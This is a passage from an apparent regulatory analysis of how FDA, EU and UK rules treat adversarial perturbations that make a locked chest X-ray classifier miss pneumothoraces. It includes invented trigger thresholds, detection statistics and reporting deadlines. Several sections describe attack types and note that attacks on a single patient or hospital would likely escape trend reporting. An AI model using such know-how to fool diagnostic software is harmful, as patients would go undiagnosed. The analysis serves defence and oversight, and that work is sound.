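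Manufacturers have started to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a locked model for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. The manufacturer retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the manufacturer had to check that it was no worse for particular groups of patients.

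### Could a plan cover an attack nobody has seen yet?

Adversarial training may fit into such a plan, although it differs from the FDA's main example. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Its main example of a performance change is retraining on new data from the intended patients, with "the same type and range of input signal." An adversarial X-ray is partly the work of an attacker, but its pixel values are within the normal range. The FDA's list of things that retraining might change also includes data augmentation and the loss function, both of which adversarial training changes.

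The guidance also has a useful model for such a change. In another invented example, a manufacturer may make an imaging system find lesions faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above preset levels. The manufacturer of the example device could treat resistance to attack in the same way:

- **Trigger:** an attack that changes no pixel by more than 4 grey levels removes over 20% of correct flags.
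- **Change:** adversarial training of the existing network, with the same architecture.
- **Ordinary images:** sensitivity and specificity fall by less than 3 percentage points.
- **Attacked images:** at least 80% of correct flags survive the new attack and every earlier attack on the manufacturer's list.

This entry describes a type of attack, so it could cover attacks that nobody had invented when the FDA authorized the plan. It would cover the universal perturbation from the earlier example, which changes pixels by up to 4 grey levels. The manufacturer would need a new submission to retrain against a visible patch or a diffusion attack with no cap on pixel changes, because the entry covers neither.

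A change that the plan lists could still need a new submission if the testing departs from the protocol. This happens in the FDA's ventilator example, where the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A new attack might likewise count as a new test method. The manufacturer could try to prevent this by writing into the protocol how it will add attacks to its list and that it will never remove one. It should ask the FDA before relying on this, because reviewers may find a growing list too vague.

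The test on ordinary images may be harder to pass than it looks. Suppose specificity really has fallen by 2 points, and the manufacturer must show that it has fallen by less than 3. It runs both versions on the same n healthy X-rays. The new version wrongly flags 5% that the old one got right, and gets right 3% that the old one wrongly flagged (both figures are invented). The standard error of the difference is

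√((0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²) / n) ≈ 0.282 / √n

For 95% confidence, 1.96 standard errors must fit into the remaining 1 point, which requires

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.282 / 0.01)² ≈ 3,055

Even with this many X-rays, the manufacturer would pass only about half the time, because chance could easily make the fall look larger than it is. Qure.ai tested its pneumothorax product on 412 healthy X-rays, about a seventh as many. The manufacturer should therefore collect a much larger test set in advance, since it won't have time after someone publishes an attack.

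A repair made under a plan might also do little for competing products. By law, a new product that cites the repaired device as its predicate must compare itself with the version the FDA cleared before the changes. A competitor could therefore show that its product is equivalent to the vulnerable classifier until the repaired version gets its own clearance in a later submission.

### How many products have a plan

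*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology products. The two counts are hard to reconcile because, if both were right, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 together. The researchers probably identified AI devices or plans in different ways.

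On either count, most manufacturers would need a new 510(k) to release a retrained classifier. The share of products with a plan is even lower across the whole market, since hundreds of them are older than the first plan. Hospitals also have limited information about the plans that exist. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the public records covered all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

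### Risk can rise while the device stays the same

These rules apply when a manufacturer wants to change its device, which works well for a catheter. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the FDA stretched a system designed for physical objects to cover software, and then statistical models.

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen had made a related criticism in "Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine," published in *Science* in 2019. Once a regulator has found a model safe and effective, it can either authorize only that version or allow the model to keep learning. They called this choice the "update problem." They thought regulators should focus less on planning for future changes to the algorithm and more on continuously monitoring its risks.

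A locked classifier cleared in 2024 has the same parameters in 2026, but adversarial images may have become a greater risk to patients because someone has published a better attack or the hospital has connected the PACS to a less secure network. The manufacturer has changed nothing, so the FDA has no change to review. Section 524B partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers of newer products to look for vulnerabilities after sale.

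Conventional software can have the same problem. Kim's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. He attributes the deaths to software that the manufacturer reused from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one.

An update to the model is subject to the FDA's rules, and it also makes earlier security tests out of date. A manufacturer that knows version 1 withstands changes of 3 grey levels still knows little about whether version 2 does, even if the two are equally accurate.

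### Every copy can fail together

Physical devices tend to fail one at a time, as parts wear out or a technician makes a mistake, so the first few failures serve as a warning to everyone else. But copies of a locked classifier all have the same parameters, so a perturbation that fools the software at one hospital will fool it at every hospital with that version.

Suppose 500 hospitals each own a machine with a 2% chance of developing a fault in a given year. About 10 machines will fail each year, and more than 25 failures would be very rare. Now suppose the 500 hospitals use the same classifier, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone publishes a universal perturbation for it. The average is still 10 affected hospitals a year, but in 49 years out of 50 there are none, and in the other year all 500 are affected. A long record without incidents is therefore much less reassuring for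 the classifier than for the machines.

A single flaw in ordinary software can also affect many companies' devices, as the Axeda advisory showed. With ordinary software, however, a manufacturer can usually correct the faulty code without changing everything else the program does.

If every hospital gets the same updated model, a single perturbation can still work at all of them. The FDA's guidance also allows plans under which the model adapts to each hospital. This would make one perturbation less likely to work everywhere, but probably not by much, because attacks often transfer between similar models. A manufacturer whose product adapted to 50 hospitals would also have 50 versions to test.

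Even a single update can leave several versions in use, because some hospitals may delay or decline it. Those hospitals keep the old weakness, and an attacker may learn what it was from the release notes. The FDA advises manufacturers to assess a vulnerability separately for every version still in use.

### A repair can change every answer

Retraining a model to fix one flaw may change how it behaves elsewhere, whereas an engineer who replaces a cracked valve can reasonably assume that the rest of the machine works as before. Kim explains that the effects of individual parameters in a neural network are too entangled to separate, and that even training on the same data in a different order can produce a different model.

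Suppose the retrained example device still flags 180 of 200 pneumothoraces in a month. It finds 8 that the old version would have missed, but misses 8 that the old version would have found. Sensitivity is still 90%, and a monthly control chart would show nothing unusual, but eight patients no longer get an early warning. If those eight have something in common, such as a particular scanner or an old lung scar, the repair has created a new problem for patients like them.

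Repairs outside a locked classifier change much less. Adding a signature check or a filter for a known pattern doesn't alter the score for any genuine X-ray, so the manufacturer mainly has to check that the new part doesn't reject too many images.

The FDA's guidance deals with this risk quite well by calling for manufacturers to test the entire device after each change and compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one. In *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the law firm King & Spalding calls the requirement to test the whole device a "significant barrier" for models that learn continuously. The requirement seems worth keeping for a classifier that someone may be trying to fool. Attackers could also tamper with the data used for retraining, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they would prevent this.

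### Proving that a repair worked

A hospital can test a replaced battery and be confident that it works, but a manufacturer that has retrained its classifier can show only that the new version resists the attacks used in testing. Someone may soon find a stronger attack, and certified robustness guarantees cover image changes too small to be much help.

Manufacturers can more easily prove that a signature check works, because its task is much simpler. They can change one pixel and confirm that the software shows a warning. Forging a signature would require the scanner's secret key or a break in the underlying cryptography. A filter falls in between, since manufacturers can test it only on patterns they know.

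The FDA ends a recall once it is satisfied that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. For a retrained classifier, the agency can confirm that every hospital has installed the new version, but it remains uncertain whether that version is hard to fool. The manufacturer should therefore keep testing it with adversarial attacks after the recall ends.

### The case for keeping models locked

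None of this justifies letting a classifier learn while hospitals use it. Kim writes that all current medical AI models are locked, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, says marketed products generally are. A locked model is much easier to investigate. The simple check for tampering, in which a hospital reruns an archived X-ray, works because a locked model always gives the same answer for the same image. If the classifier had learned from thousands of other X-rays in the meantime, a different answer would not prove tampering.

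A fixed model is also simpler to recall. The manufacturer can identify the affected version by its number, find out which hospitals have it and restore an earlier one if an update goes wrong. If the model changed every day, the manufacturer might struggle to tell which version had read a particular patient's X-ray.

The FDA can also fairly reply that it no longer treats devices as finished when they go on sale. Solaiman describes its "total product life cycle" approach, which covers a device from design to everyday use. Section 524B and predetermined change control plans both fit this approach. In its questions about these plans, the FDA asks how manufacturers will track diagnostic errors that don't qualify as adverse events, which would include most misses caused by an attack on triage software.

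Kim answers that this approach depends on surveillance and timely action after sale, and that the FDA has a poor record on both. He has a point about adversarial images, because so few attacks would lead to an adverse-event report. A regulator would be making a mistake if it accepted less testing before sale because it expected to catch adversarial flaws later.

His proposed solutions are less convincing for this flaw. Among other options, he considers regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA center for it. Doctors would learn much more from drug-style clinical trials about how well these products work, but nobody in an ordinary trial tries to fool the software.

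He also suggests that simple linear models raise no concerns beyond those of ordinary software, because experts can examine each parameter separately. That may be reasonable for other risks, but the linear classifier described earlier stopped flagging an image after a change of 2 grey levels per pixel, even though an inspector could read every weight. To find this weakness, the inspector would have to add up the weights or attack the classifier. The FDA could ask for such an attack under its existing rules.

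## How European and British rules would handle the same flaw

If the manufacturer also sold the example device in Germany and Great Britain, the same perturbations would fool the software there, and radiologists would have the same trouble telling an attack from an ordinary miss. But the manufacturer would have to look harder for problems and report some of them sooner. From 2028, it might also have to make its classifier withstand attacks in order to comply with EU rules.

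Independent organizations called notified bodies certify most imaging AI before sale in the EU, and each country's regulator (its "competent authority") supervises it afterwards. The example device would probably be in class IIa or IIb, the middle two of four risk classes.

### A duty to collect data

Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to gather data on a device's quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically" for as long as the device is in use. The FDA has set no comparable control for triage software, so a US manufacturer can largely wait for complaints.

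The manufacturer chooses its methods and describes them in a surveillance plan. One company might send hospitals a yearly questionnaire, while another might compare the software's results with radiologists' reports and calculate its sensitivity. Both could claim to collect data actively, but only the second would have much chance of noticing five extra misses a month.

The manufacturer also writes a periodic safety update report, at least once a year for class IIb devices and every two years for class IIa. The report must include sales figures, an estimate of the number and type of patients and, where practicable, how often hospitals use the device. MAUDE has no such figures, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. But for a device like this one, the report goes to the notified body, and to the authorities only if they ask. Hospitals and researchers normally don't see it.

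### Reporting serious incidents

The European deadlines are shorter than the American ones, and Great Britain has adopted the same periods as the EU:

| | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Death, or unexpected serious harm | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 30 days | 15 days |

For a hidden pneumothorax, the rule on doubtful cases probably matters more than the deadlines. An EU manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. The US exception for medical judgment gives manufacturers more discretion not to report.

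The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on the AI Act, quotes the device law's definition of an incident, which includes any "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. A pneumothorax that the device misses and a radiologist finds three hours late could qualify as a serious incident even if the patient is fine. But the manufacturer could argue that one miss by a device with 90% sensitivity is neither a malfunction nor a deterioration.

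In the EU, the manufacturer might have to defend that reply. If a doctor reports a suspected serious incident to the national authority, the authority must make sure the manufacturer hears about it. A manufacturer that disagrees has to explain why, and the authority can overrule it and require a full report. The manufacturer must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect later findings. For the example device, that should mean saving the old version of the classifier before installing a retrained one.

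This happens only if somebody suspects the software. The regulation requires EU countries to encourage doctors and patients to report, but it does not require hospitals to report, although some national laws do.

### Would a trend report reveal an attack?

Article 88 covers incidents that are not serious. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in their frequency or severity above what it had foreseen in its documentation. This applies only if the rise significantly affects the balance of benefit and risk and creates a potentially unacceptable risk to patients. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period.

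It is unclear what manufacturers of imaging software should count. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, the parallel law on laboratory tests has a category for "expected erroneous results." *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting*, a 2025 draft, says that the comparison for those tests is with the device's stated performance. That would suit the example device, whose label states how often it should be wrong. But the Medical Device Regulation, which covers imaging software, refers to "side-effects" instead, so a manufacturer that doesn't regard ordinary misses as incidents has almost nothing to count.

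Suppose the manufacturer does count them, and 50 hospitals use the device. An attacker hides five pneumothoraces a month that the software would have flagged, either at one hospital or at all 50. The table shows the rise over a year and, in brackets, how many standard deviations of normal variation that rise equals. It assumes, as before, that 0.6% of misses lead to a complaint.

| Attack | Extra complaints (normally 72 a year) | Extra measured misses (normally 12,000 a year) |
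|---|---|---|
| One patient | 0.006 (under 0.001) | 1 (0.01) |
| One hospital | 0.36 (0.04) | 60 (0.6) |
| All 50 hospitals | 18 (2.1) | 3,000 (29) |

Trend reporting would easily catch the broad attack if the manufacturer measured misses. If it only counted complaints, detection would depend on its chosen threshold. A threshold of two standard deviations would detect the rise in slightly more than half of such years, and a threshold of three would detect it in about one in five.

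To find the attack on one hospital, the manufacturer would have to test each hospital separately, and even then detection might take most of a year. No method would reveal an attack on one patient.

Even a clear rise might not be reportable, because the manufacturer could argue that the software still does far more good than harm. That argument is plausible for 60 delayed diagnoses a year but much less plausible for 3,000.

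### When a researcher finds the flaw first

Suppose a researcher sends the manufacturer a universal perturbation that nobody has used on a patient. No incident has occurred, so the deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't apply. But under Article 83, a manufacturer whose surveillance shows a need for preventive action must take that action and inform the authorities. In the US, a manufacturer that considers the risk controlled can usually fix the flaw in a routine update without telling the FDA.

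If the manufacturer sends hospitals a filter for the pattern, the fix would probably count as a "field safety corrective action," the EU's term for a correction or withdrawal that reduces the risk of a serious incident. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer must report the action before starting it. A US manufacturer can report afterwards, and sometimes doesn't have to report at all. In the EU, the manufacturer must also send users a notice explaining the reason for the action "without understating the level of risk," and enter the notice in a public database.

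Under the rules now in force, the biggest difference in Europe would be that competitors and hospitals would be more likely to hear about the flaw. But the Medical Device Regulation has no explicit equivalent of section 524B's requirement for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so the researcher might have more trouble getting the manufacturer's attention.

### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that explicitly covers adversarial flaws. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs. Their protections must include, "where appropriate," measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The FDA's draft guidance recommends similar measures but does not require them.

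The duty to detect attacks is useful because it gives manufacturers a reason to keep a hash of every image or build in the rerun check. Other parts of the article are weaker. Its limit to unauthorized third parties arguably excludes a dishonest clinic that alters its own images, although the clause on adversarial examples doesn't repeat that limit. The article requires manufacturers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how small a change defeats the system.

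The EU AI Act also sets no pass mark. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in Article 15 and hope their analysis will help the people writing the standards.

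### Whether and when it applies to medical devices

The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, and needs certification by a notified body. That includes most imaging AI. Industry groups wanted only the device rules to apply, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but the final compromise rejected it, according to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

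The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, turned that compromise into law and postponed the main duties. These are the dates that matter for the example device:

- **August 2, 2027:** deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection
- **September 2, 2027:** deadline for guidance on plans for monitoring AI after sale
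- **August 2, 2028:** the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, start to apply to medical devices
- **August 2, 2030:** deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones

The Commission could in principle limit Article 15 for medical devices, but it would have to show that device law protects patients at least as well. That would be difficult for adversarial images because the Medical Device Regulation doesn't mention them.

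A bigger gap is the exemption for older designs. If the manufacturer sells its first unit in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Adversarial training might well count as a significant change. The manufacturer could then avoid the law on adversarial images by leaving its vulnerable classifier unchanged, much as a US manufacturer can with section 524B. The 2030 deadline may close part of this gap if Europe's many public hospitals count as "public authorities."

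### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance," according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. This includes compliance with Article 15, so a manufacturer would have to check whether a locked classifier still withstands attacks as attack methods improve, which change control doesn't require.

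Manufacturers can include this work in their existing surveillance plan if the protection is equivalent, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*. That seems sensible, provided the combined plan covers attacks as well as complaints.

Article 73, on serious incidents, adds almost nothing for this flaw. The European Commission's *Article 73* page shows that for medical devices, AI Act reports cover only one of the four types of serious incident. That type is a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. Harm to a patient's health falls under the device rules instead. This avoids duplicate reports, but Article 73 then provides no other way to catch an attack too subtle to be caught under the device rules.

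Articles 72 and 73 probably have no practical effect on the example device before August 2028. The 2026 amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains them, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk doesn't apply until that date.

These rules could still change, because the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations in December 2025. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains that the proposal would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. For products in that section, Articles 15, 72 and 73 don't apply directly, so any duty to resist adversarial images would have to come from device law.

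Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the EU's member governments must still agree on the proposal. If they agree to move medical devices and don't write an equivalent duty into device law, the EU will drop its only explicit rule on this flaw before the rule has applied to any medical device.

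### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

Great Britain's surveillance rules took effect on June 16, 2025, and largely follow the EU's. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 require a surveillance plan, periodic safety reports, serious-incident reports and trend reports. The regulations apply to devices that companies place on the market or put into service from that date, including those with EU certification. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them.

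The example device's manufacturer would therefore face the same choice between measuring misses and counting complaints, with the same consequences for detecting an attack. But Britain still classifies software under rules derived from older EU directives, which put some diagnostic software in class I. Manufacturers of class I devices generally certify their own products and need to update their surveillance report only every three years.

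Britain has no equivalent of Article 15. The MHRA has been looking at AI separately, through a testing program, the AI Airlock, and a national commission set up in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. One of the first Airlock projects tested a service that monitors AI performance in hospitals, which could help detect drift and large attacks. The commission's advice does not bind manufacturers, so the MHRA or the government would have to take further action to create any new duty to test for adversarial images.

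Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations under its post-Brexit trade arrangements. The UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* confirms that the proposed revision would also apply there, with the MHRA as the regulator. A company selling across the UK could therefore have to follow two sets of rules under the same agency.

### Have these duties found faults the US missed?

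A limited search found no case in which the EU or British duties exposed a fault in imaging AI that the US system had missed, and none involving an adversarial image.

The closest thing to a comparison is Ren and colleagues' study of AI device recalls. Seven of the recalled devices had a European safety notice but no report in MAUDE, which might suggest the European system works better.

But manufacturers had also recalled all seven in the US, so the US system as a whole did not miss those faults. EU law requires manufacturers to report corrections they make in other countries if they sell the same device in the EU and the problem could affect it there, so some of the European notices may have followed American recalls. To find out, researchers would need to know who discovered each fault and when, but much of that information is in periodic reports and company files they can't see.
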